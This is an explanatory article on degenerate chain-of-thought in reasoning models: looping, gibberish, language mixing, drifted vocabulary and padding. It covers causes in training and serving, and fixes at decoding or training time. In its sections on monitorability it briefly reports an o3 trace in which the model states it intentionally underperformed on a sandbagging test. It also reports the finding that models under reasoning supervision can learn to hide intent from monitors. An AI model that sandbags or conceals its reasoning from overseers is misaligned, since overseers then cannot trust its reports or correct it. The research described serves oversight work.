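# Fixing degenerate chain-of-thought at decoding time or in training

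## What is degenerate chain-of-thought, and where can it be fixed?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives its final answer. Most of this text reads like ordinary working notes, but some of it degenerates. It repeats itself, turns into nonsense, switches languages for no reason, or uses familiar words in senses that a reader cannot know. Developers can address this while the model runs, by changing the procedure that picks each word, or earlier, by changing how they train the model.

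Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. The problem splits the letters A to L at random into six pairs, writes each pair as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, sorts the six words, and asks for the probability that the last word contains G. The model first counted the possible pairings correctly. Then it restated, in slightly different wordings, that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. It moved on, restated the goal of the problem several times, and reached the pairs that contain G, where it repeated "the word is the two letters in order" without ever moving on. The researchers gave the text up to that last loop to QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs OpenThinker was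 trained on. QwQ-32B continued without looping and found most of the steps of the solution.

### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *u*, and *T* is a setting called temperature, then

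$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The most probable token's share rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its share approaches 100%, which gives greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token. At any temperature above zero, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In both cases, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so what the model has already written, including any repetition, affects what comes next.

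This whole procedure is called decoding, and it has other settings. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

### An old fault that came back

Language models were getting stuck in loops before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeated itself under beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, and became incoherent when they sampled from the full distribution. Given the opening of a mock news story about unicorns in the Andes, it produced the name of a Mexican university over and over under beam search, and incoherent prose about "Bolivian Cavalleros"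 under sampling. The researchers blamed the incoherence on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often, and proposed nucleus sampling to cut off the tail. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition, for nearly every phrase they tried. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reported the same effect for whole sentences, with a single earlier copy in the context making a repeat more likely in over 90% of cases.

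Long reasoning has brought back repetition, a problem that had seemed to be fading for a few years. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found, across five datasets, that models repeat themselves more when their training text is more repetitive, and examined how larger models and instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies) reduce repetition. Pipis and colleagues later ran nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, and every one looped under greedy decoding. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Several instruction-tuned models without reasoning training hardly looped, though not all such models avoided it. Reasoning data is full of backtracking and restating, which are easy to repeat. The next section covers the mechanisms.

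### Where each remedy acts

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. Decoding only reads those scores. The usual order of the stages is this:

| Stage | What the developer does | Remedies that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict the next token on a vast body of text | Removing repetitive text, or reducing its influence |
| Midtraining | Continues that training on a smaller, selected mix, often with reasoning traces in it | Choosing or filtering traces for readability |
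| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Trains the model to imitate chosen examples | Readable worked traces; traces that try something new after a failure |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Lets the model attempt tasks and makes rewarded outputs more probable | Reward penalties on repetition, length or mixed languages |
| Decoding | Runs the finished model | Temperature, repetition penalties, budget forcing (ending or extending the reasoning to control its length), forced stopping |

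In practice, developers may fine-tune again after RL. The order still matters because RL builds on what the model already tends to write, its prior. In most reasoning training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward readable reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before RL substantially raised measures of how much the model's answer depended on its reasoning and of whether an outside verifier could reach the same answer from that reasoning.

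A decoding fix leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the operator can switch it off and compare outputs on the same prompt with and without it. But it cannot supply a step that the model never learned to take, which is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. A training fix changes what the model tends to write on every prompt, including untested ones, and recovering the earlier behaviour requires a saved copy of the earlier weights. Training can correct the cause of a fault or remove only its visible sign, and a later section describes tests that distinguish the two.

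### Six kinds of bad text

Verbatim loops are the easiest to detect. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive tokens appears at least 20 times. When they loosened the rule to runs of 10 that appear 10 times, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula needed repeatedly in the working. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) also requires the text to hit its length limit without finishing, so an equation written twice on the way to an answer does not count.

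In a loop of meaning, the model repeats the same idea in different words. In another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake that forced the last digit to be zero, which the problem rules out. It started again, made the same mistake, and reached the same contradiction five more times. A program that counts repeated strings can miss this kind of loop. Loops of meaning and verbatim loops are related. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that a shift in meaning, often at a word like "Wait" or "But", tends to come before sentences start repeating word for word.

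Gibberish has no recoverable meaning, or at least none that readers have found. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote perfectly coherent final answers. OpenAI's o3 produced the best-known examples, including "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

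Language mixing looks similar but can be quite orderly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI's system card (2026), the safety report published with the model. It found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, and they were more frequent where the reasoning had already fallen into repetitive loops.

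Drifted vocabulary is harder to catch than a stray "disclaim" because the text still looks normal. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed o3 through part of its RL training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever outside the task's story might be checking or grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this change.

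Padding is fluent text that may be correct but doesn't help the model reach the answer. Usually, the model is checking a result that was already right. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which such checks rarely caught an error and suppressing them cut the number of tokens by 20.3%.

These faults need not share a cause, even within a single model. In the discussion around *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a participant who had studied o3's traces attributed the repeated filler almost entirely to safety training. The drift in meaning had appeared earlier, during RL for capabilities. No single remedy fixes all the faults either. A higher temperature may break a verbatim loop, but it will not restore the dictionary meaning of "watchers", and a reward for staying in one language does not reduce padding.

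Researchers still disagree about how common the bad text is. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade the reasoning of five models from 2025 and found average legibility above 97% for each. R1 scored 99.2%, which conflicts with the finding that R1 is often illegible. They graded only traces that had led to correct answers on hard problems, which may explain part of the difference.

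### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Emmons and colleagues call a trace legible if a person can read and follow it. Confused or wrong reasoning may still get full marks for legibility. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps the answer needs. A trace that contains every step but is in a language the user cannot read could score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

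Faithfulness concerns how the text relates to the computation behind it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a step as faithful only if the model's internal activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable by a given kind of monitor if the monitor detects it from the trace or the response better than a simple baseline does on fresh cases.

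The standard example of legible but unfaithful reasoning is a multiple-choice question with a hint added to the prompt. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how the hint shifts the model's answers even when the reasoning never mentions it. The reader sees a clear argument for option B and no sign that the hint influenced the choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But even if the reasoning counts as faithful, the omission matters when monitoring for the influence of hints.

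An o3 trace quoted in 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) shows the opposite case. The trace comes from a test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and contains the sentence "Our internal reasoning shows we intentionally underperformed". It then degenerates into "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", each repeated ten or more times, before becoming coherent enough to state that the model purposely withheld ability. The prose is very poor, but a monitor could flag the trace from its readable sentences alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard tasks, and asking what the scratchpad reveals. Most safety work does not need the chain of thought to be accurate about every internal step.

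Li and colleagues show how easily evidence for one property can be mistaken for evidence of another. In their first study, a model looked for security holes in code. Altering an internal direction linked to its stated reasoning changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is suggestive evidence at the edge of statistical significance. A jury of three language models then judged the analyses, given the code, the trace and the reference answer. It matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have matched 53%. In their second study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is weak evidence about the reasoning text.

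### Why oversight depends on the difference

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading models' reasoning can serve as a safety measure, but that it may not keep working. They point out that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Pretraining on human writing makes it likely that the text keeps its ordinary meaning. Even so, the incriminating part of the reasoning may not appear in the text, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all.

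Korbak and colleagues then list ways this could fail. More RL on outcomes alone could make the text drift away from readable English, since the reward does not depend on readability. Directly supervising the reasoning, for instance to make it shorter or fit a certain style, could make it a less faithful record. Training only the final answers to look good can also push the reasoning to look good, because the same weights produce both. And new architectures might do long reasoning internally without writing any of it down.

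Anyone trying to repair degenerate reasoning has to trade the first two dangers off against each other. Leaving the text alone during RL risks drift, but penalising bad text is itself direct supervision. In a March 2025 post on chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI warned that models under strong supervision of this kind can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues allow that such supervision might make models reason more safely, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. They also suggest that if monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

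## Why do reasoning models get stuck in loops?

Loops are easier to study than most degenerate reasoning because a program can count them and researchers can reproduce them in very small models. Pipis and colleagues trace loops mainly to imperfect learning. When a model can't tell which next step is useful, it spreads its probability over many candidates. An easy step, such as restating the problem, can then become the single most probable choice. *Circular Reasoning*, which introduced a benchmark meant to provoke loops, disputes that limited capacity causes them.

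### Looping on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME and drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Each response could run to about 30,000 tokens. They used no repetition penalty and counted only verbatim loops, by the strict rule given earlier. Most of the models were products of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on text that a stronger one (the teacher) has written. The greedy-decoding results were:

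| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 43% / 45% |

The "plus" version of Phi-4-reasoning had a light round of RL on top of distillation, which made almost no difference.

Under greedy decoding, models in every family except Phi-4 looped significantly more on hard problems than on easy ones. For each model, the researchers ranked problems by how often the model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the five hardest and five easiest in each set of 15. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, so difficulty can't explain every loop. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely, and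 they reached that point more often on easy problems.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model. Its longest traces were also its most repetitive, and the repetition was worst on the tasks where it scored lowest. This is only a correlation, and loops could themselves lower the scores because they prevent the model from finishing its answer.

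### Errors in learning

OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, so the student's probabilities must differ from the teacher's in ways that increase looping. Pipis and colleagues call such differences errors in learning.

They looked for these errors in the two traces described in the previous section. In the problem about pairs of letters, they cut the student's text where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations, but only 1 of the student's, contained at least one insight needed for the solution. In the problem about numbers divisible by 22, they cut the text at the first contradiction. All 50 of the teacher's continuations fixed the mistake, compared with 19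 of the student's.

The teacher, QwQ-32B, could get stuck too. Later in the divisibility problem, the student kept listing the same sums of three digits. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text up to that point, all five of its greedy continuations fell into the same loop. It had recovered every time when it started from the earlier contradiction. This is one trace, but it suggests that a long stretch of confused text can make even a better model repeat itself.

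The gap between teacher and student also appears outside mathematics. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small models that are trained to use tools by imitating a teacher's actions and stagnate more than the teacher does.

### The star-graph task

Nobody knows the exact probabilities behind a real teacher's reasoning, so Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task in which they set the probabilities. They adapted it from a path-finding task that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan published in 2024. A start node leads to a root with five branches, and the end of one branch is the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections, and must write out a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start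 with probability 0.3. The forward step represents the next step of a proof, and the jump represents backtracking or restating.

Almost every decision here is easy. To jump back, the model only has to copy the label of the start node. Past the root, each node has a single exit, so the model can look up the next step in the list. But at the root, it has to work out which of five branches ends at the goal. Transformers learn the easy steps first, and gradient-based training then has great difficulty finding the rule for the choice at the root, even in a model large enough to represent it.

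Proposition 3.1 of the paper describes what such a student learns. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations. In situation *i*, the teacher takes a hard action specific to that situation with probability 1 − *p*, and the same easy action with probability *p*. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: *q*₀ for the easy action and *q*₁ to *qₙ* for the hard ones. Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss:

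$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint, the minimum satisfies

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu, \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

Solving for the probabilities and adding them up gives 1/μ = 1, so μ = 1. The student therefore learns the right probability for the easy action, *q*₀ = *p*, and divides the rest equally among the hard ones, *qᵢ* = (1 − *p*)/*n*.

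With five branches and *p* = 0.3, the student gives each branch a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the jump back to the start 0.3. The teacher's most probable action at the root is to move forward. The student also gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, but the jump is more probable than any single branch. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the start, moves to the root (an easy step, with probability 0.7), and jumps back again.

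This happens whenever *p* > (1 − *p*)/*n*, which rearranges to

$$n > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For *p* = 0.3, the threshold is about 2.3, so three indistinguishable branches are enough. If the teacher went back only 5% of the time, the student would have to confuse at least 20 branches. This fits the finding that several instruction-tuned models hardly loop, since their training text contains less backtracking and restating.

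The same argument applies to a step of several tokens, because the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But the proposition assumes that the student can't distinguish the options at all, and there is no obvious way to count the alternatives to a real step in a proof. The proposition shows that ordinary training can produce loops from data in which the teacher mostly makes progress, but it doesn't prove that OpenThinker's loops began this way.

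Under greedy decoding, a 12-layer Transformer trained from scratch on 2 million walks bounced between the start and the root for a while, then picked a branch more or less arbitrarily. The proposition assumes a student that ignores its history, whereas a Transformer can react to having gone back many times. With branches of two steps instead of four, the 12-layer model learned the right choice and stopped looping. On the shorter graph, a 2-layer model still went back about 10 times per walk on average, and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Limited capacity can therefore make a step hard even when a larger model learns it easily.

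The paper's current version corrects these artificial experiments. The original code did not mask padding, the filler that brings training examples to equal length, during training, so the researchers retrained the affected models. Some details changed, including how far models overestimate the probability of going back. On the short-branch graph, the corrected 12-layer model gives going back an average probability of 0.29, close to the 0.3 in its training walks, while the 1-layer model gives it 0.53 when each walk counts equally. The main conclusions stayed the same, and the error did not affect the experiments on real language models.

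### Mistakes that come back

Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks choose among the five branches at random, return to the start from a wrong end point, and stop at the goal. A perfectly trained model would give each branch a probability of 0.2. In the experiments of Pipis and colleagues, the trained model gave its most probable branch about 0.21. That error hardly matters with sampling, but greedy decoding takes the most probable branch every time. When the walk returns to the start, the model makes almost the same error again, so it chooses the same branch and reaches the same wrong end point. If the errors varied independently from visit to visit, greedy decoding would eventually try other branches.

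These temporally correlated errors can combine with a hard step. In a version with ten branches, the teacher takes the correct one half the time and divides the other half equally among four wrong ones, at 0.125 each. Suppose the student can't tell the branches apart at first and goes down a wrong one. Back at the root, it can recognise that branch from the walk so far, and it has learned that walks return to such a branch with probability 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is spread over nine branches it still can't distinguish, at about 0.097 each, so the branch that just failed is now the most probable choice. Under greedy decoding, the trained model visited its most-visited branch nearly 17 times on average and reached the goal in 15% of walks.

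The divisibility trace fits this pattern, since the same faulty equation comes back after each restart. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, show mathematically why noticing a contradiction may not be enough to break the loop. They model reasoning as a series of attempts of up to *n* steps. After each failure, a reflection marks one step as wrong and makes it less probable. If reflections catch errors in the first half of an attempt only after the model has eliminated all those in the second half, the chance of a correct first step can stay the same through almost 2^(*n*/2) failures. To avoid this, the model has to trace the contradiction back to the step that caused it.

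### Why a loop keeps going

In both OpenThinker traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues call this rising confidence a catalyst because it strengthens a loop that something else started.

In their standard star-graph models, going back did not make further returns more likely. On the five-branch graph with hard choices, the probability of going back stayed near 0.3 or drifted down, however often the model had already gone back. The researchers then replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only bounced between the start and the root. With this change, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 in most walks, and at a temperature of 0.2 the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34. The model had learned from a tiny share of looping text that repetition predicts more repetition.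 In the version with equally likely branches, the effect required 1% of such walks, and the favourite branch's average probability then rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth.

The catalyst matters because even a fairly small chance of escape usually ends a loop. A model with a 5% chance of leaving at each repetition has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of still looping after 100 repetitions. If its chance of leaving drops to 0.01%, it has about a 99% chance of still looping. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measures loops this way and calls a near-zero chance of escape a lock.

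*Circular Reasoning* examined a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen and found that its attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, put most of its weight on the first and most recent tokens. As repeated text filled the recent part of the context, the model attended more and more to that text. Its internal activations for the same word also became almost identical from one cycle to the next. These observations describe the model's behavior during a loop but don't prove that attention causes the loop.

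*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It identified features, or recurring patterns in a model's activations, that become much more active when endless repetition starts and stay that way. Adjusting their strength changed how much the model repeated itself. The same features are also active during normal, useful repetition, so there may be no feature that causes only looping and that a developer could safely turn off.

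### LoopBench and two kinds of loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks intended to make models loop. The team designed the tasks, used GPT-5 to generate the problems, and filtered the results. Three tasks are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method) to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require the model to keep track of many linked facts or moves: the Tower of Hanoi, path planning on a grid, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles about what a group of people can deduce. The prompt tells the model not to skip any step.

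The researchers count two kinds of loop. A numerical loop is a repeating string of digits more than 500 tokens long, and a statement loop repeats one or more sentences. They ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6, and the others through their makers' services with default settings:

| Model | Numerical | Statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
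| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking mode | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

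No model tested looped on more than 10% of AIME 2025 problems at these settings. Numerical loops occur in all kinds of models, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models.

Statement loops tend to start when the model can't make further progress. In one puzzle with twelve people, Qwen3-32B found two valid ways to assign truth-tellers and liars. Its reasoning assumed there was only one, so it wrote "I must have made a mistake", tried another approach, and returned to the same two answers until it was repeating a paragraph word for word. The researchers sorted each trace's sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal activations. They found that before the verbatim loop began, the model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were also unusually frequent at this stage, and the model attended to them more. A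 program can use such signs to catch a loop early, as a later section describes.

A model can get stuck in a loop on a numerical problem without hitting a dead end, because correct working can itself be repetitive. When asked for 1 ÷ 193, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B worked out that the decimals repeat every 192 digits, but while writing them out it got stuck in a much shorter, false cycle. Other repetitive formats carry a similar risk. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of prompts for structured output and none of those for prose. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), requests for lists, such as the noble gases or US presidents, provoked loops, mostly while the model was thinking. The paper distinguishes loops that a model settles into quickly from what it calls doom looping.

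LoopBench is a stress test, and some of its published examples are flawed. The twelve-person puzzle does have two solutions, so Qwen3-32B had already solved it. A path-planning example forbids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes that sum by 1, so every route must pass through a forbidden point and the problem has no solution. Another example asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could itself be counted as a numerical loop. If many items are like these, the benchmark itself causes some of the loops it measures. Its rates are still useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how often loops occur in ordinary use.

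### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found less looping in the larger models of each family. *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link with either size or distillation, and concludes that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Its example is R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small distilled model that looped on only 15.4% of LoopBench items. The studies differ in several ways:

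| | Pipis and colleagues | *Circular Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Main problems | AIME | LoopBench |
| Main comparison | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.6 for open models |
| Repetition penalty | None | 1.1 for open models |
| What counts as a loop | A 30-token run that appears at least 20 times | Long runs of repeating digits, or repeated sentences |
| Open models compared | Within families, from 1.5B to 32B, and students with a teacher | Across families, from 7B to 32B |

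The repetition penalty could hide differences between models, since it makes exact repeats less likely in all of them. *Circular Reasoning* also leaves out the 1.5B models, which looped more on AIME than the other models in their families.

The LoopBench figures show that model size affects looping within families. Among the R1-distilled Qwen models, the combined rate of statement and numerical loops falls from 62% at 7B to 50% at 32B. At a temperature of 0.1, closer to greedy decoding, it falls from 92% to 67%. In the Qwen3 family, the combined rate barely changes from 8B to 32B, because statement loops fall from 10.4% to 4.3% while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%.

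In a third comparison, Wolf and colleagues examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 and counted how many kept restarting from a step the model had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, the share was 83% for the 1.5B R1-distilled Qwen, 52% for the 7B and 44% for the 14B. This measure captures repeated reasoning even when the wording changes, but it covers only failed attempts.

The evidence supports Pipis and colleagues' claim that larger models in the same family get stuck in reasoning loops less often. It doesn't support the same claim for loops of digits, and size is a poor guide across families, whose training data differ. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has a low loop rate, which shows that a distilled model doesn't have to loop often. Errors in learning could still explain loops, because a good small student may have learned its teacher's steps well.

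## Does garbled reasoning come from the model, and does it do any work?

Loops clearly come from the models themselves, but the source of gibberish is less certain. Much of the published evidence that open models write gibberish concerned DeepSeek's R1, and R1's gibberish disappeared when another researcher ran the model on a different company's servers. It is still unclear whether gibberish ever helps a model reach its answer, partly because people have used "helps" for two different claims.

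### The original finding

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose tested 14 models on questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and removed the answer options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade each chunk's illegibility on a scale where 1 is perfectly readable.

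The scores within one R1 trace about a reaction of bromobenzene span most of the scale. The opening, in ordinary English, scored 1. A later passage containing "sending guilty ethan Benzyne" scored 7. The last passage, which gives the answer among unrelated words and fragments, scored 8.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models wrote some text like this, more often late in a trace and on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek made R1 from, wrote almost none, so Jose suspected that RL caused it.

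Jose also tested whether the models needed the text by cutting QwQ traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or higher and making the model answer immediately from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, according to the paper's abstract.

### The same model on another server

Jose had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosting providers, and all the R1 requests went to one provider, Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 heavily and rarely seen such garbled text, and suspected that a badly configured server was the cause. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three responses to each and the same grader, but sent the requests to a different provider, Novita.

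| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 3 or higher | 79.3% | 33% |
| Responses scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita response scored above 5. In the three that scored 5, the grader criticized repetition, unclear phrasing and chemical notation, not nonsense.

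If the responses were independent, the gaps in accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the gap in correct answers could easily be chance, but the 11.5-point gap in wrong answers probably isn't. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's text had been worst. On questions whose three Targon traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing questions by Targon's worst results probably exaggerates that gap, because Targon might also have done better on a second run.

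Before the rerun, Jose had suggested instead that the clean text might have come from an altered model. The providers whose R1 wrote clean text seemed to be the ones running quantized copies, in which the weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit format. The accuracy figures also make it unlikely that Novita had the more damaged copy.

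In a reply to the post, Jose agreed that bad inference setups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose regretted relying on OpenRouter's labels instead of running capability tests on each provider, and added that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose still thought the experiments on whether models use illegible text were informative, because they relied on QwQ, a Qwen model. Jose thought the Qwen results depended less on the provider, but was not confident of this.

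Another researcher had trouble reproducing R1's gibberish (*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, 2026). Different grader models gave inconsistent scores, and some seemed to mark down Chinese words that made sense in context. This makes the high legibility that Emmons and colleagues measured for R1 less surprising.

The rerun provides no evidence about OpenAI's o3, whose odd reasoning OpenAI observed during its own training runs. o3's text also looks different from R1's. Nostalgebraist describes the output of a badly served R1 as "token soup", words that seem almost randomly drawn from the whole vocabulary, which can also appear in its final answers. o3 repeatedly uses a small set of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions".

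### How a server can garble text

A server has to format the prompt correctly, do billions of calculations at some numerical precision, store intermediate results and pick each token. An error at any of these steps can change the text while the model's weights stay the same.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in Claude. On August 25, 2025, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to some servers. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. Someone who saw only the output could have mistaken this for language mixing learned in training.

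An older fault in Claude's servers came from numerical precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the later steps to 32 bits. This mismatch could change which token ranked as most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token before choosing one. Fixing this exposed another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results, but only for some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

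Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A similar ability might explain how R1 wrote gibberish on Targon and still finished with a coherent answer, but neither Jose nor nostalgebraist tested this.

Open models often perform differently across providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discusses how the firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025. Median scores ranged from 93.3% at several providers to 36.7% at one that sells highly compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because old serving software ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, and its score rose to 93.3% after a fix. These tests measured accuracy rather than legibility, but they show how much a result can depend on how the model is served.

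Occasionally, the provider runs a different model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider), 92 matched the model they advertised. One sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved. So nostalgebraist's assumption that Novita was running R1 is reasonable.

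### What to check before retraining

If a fault arises on the server, retraining changes a model that was working properly and leaves the fault in place. It makes sense to go through the cheaper causes first:

1. **Provider.** Fix the requests to one provider, turn off automatic switching, and run the same prompts at a second provider or, better, on the developer's own service. Test capability at each one with a benchmark that needs long answers.
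2. **Numerical precision.** Record the format in which each provider runs the weights, then change only that and run the prompts again.
3. **Sampling settings.** Use the temperature and top-p that the developer recommends for this particular model, and check that the server actually applies them.
4. **Weights.** If the gibberish survives all of this, compare the model with earlier checkpoints on the same server to find the training stage where it begins.

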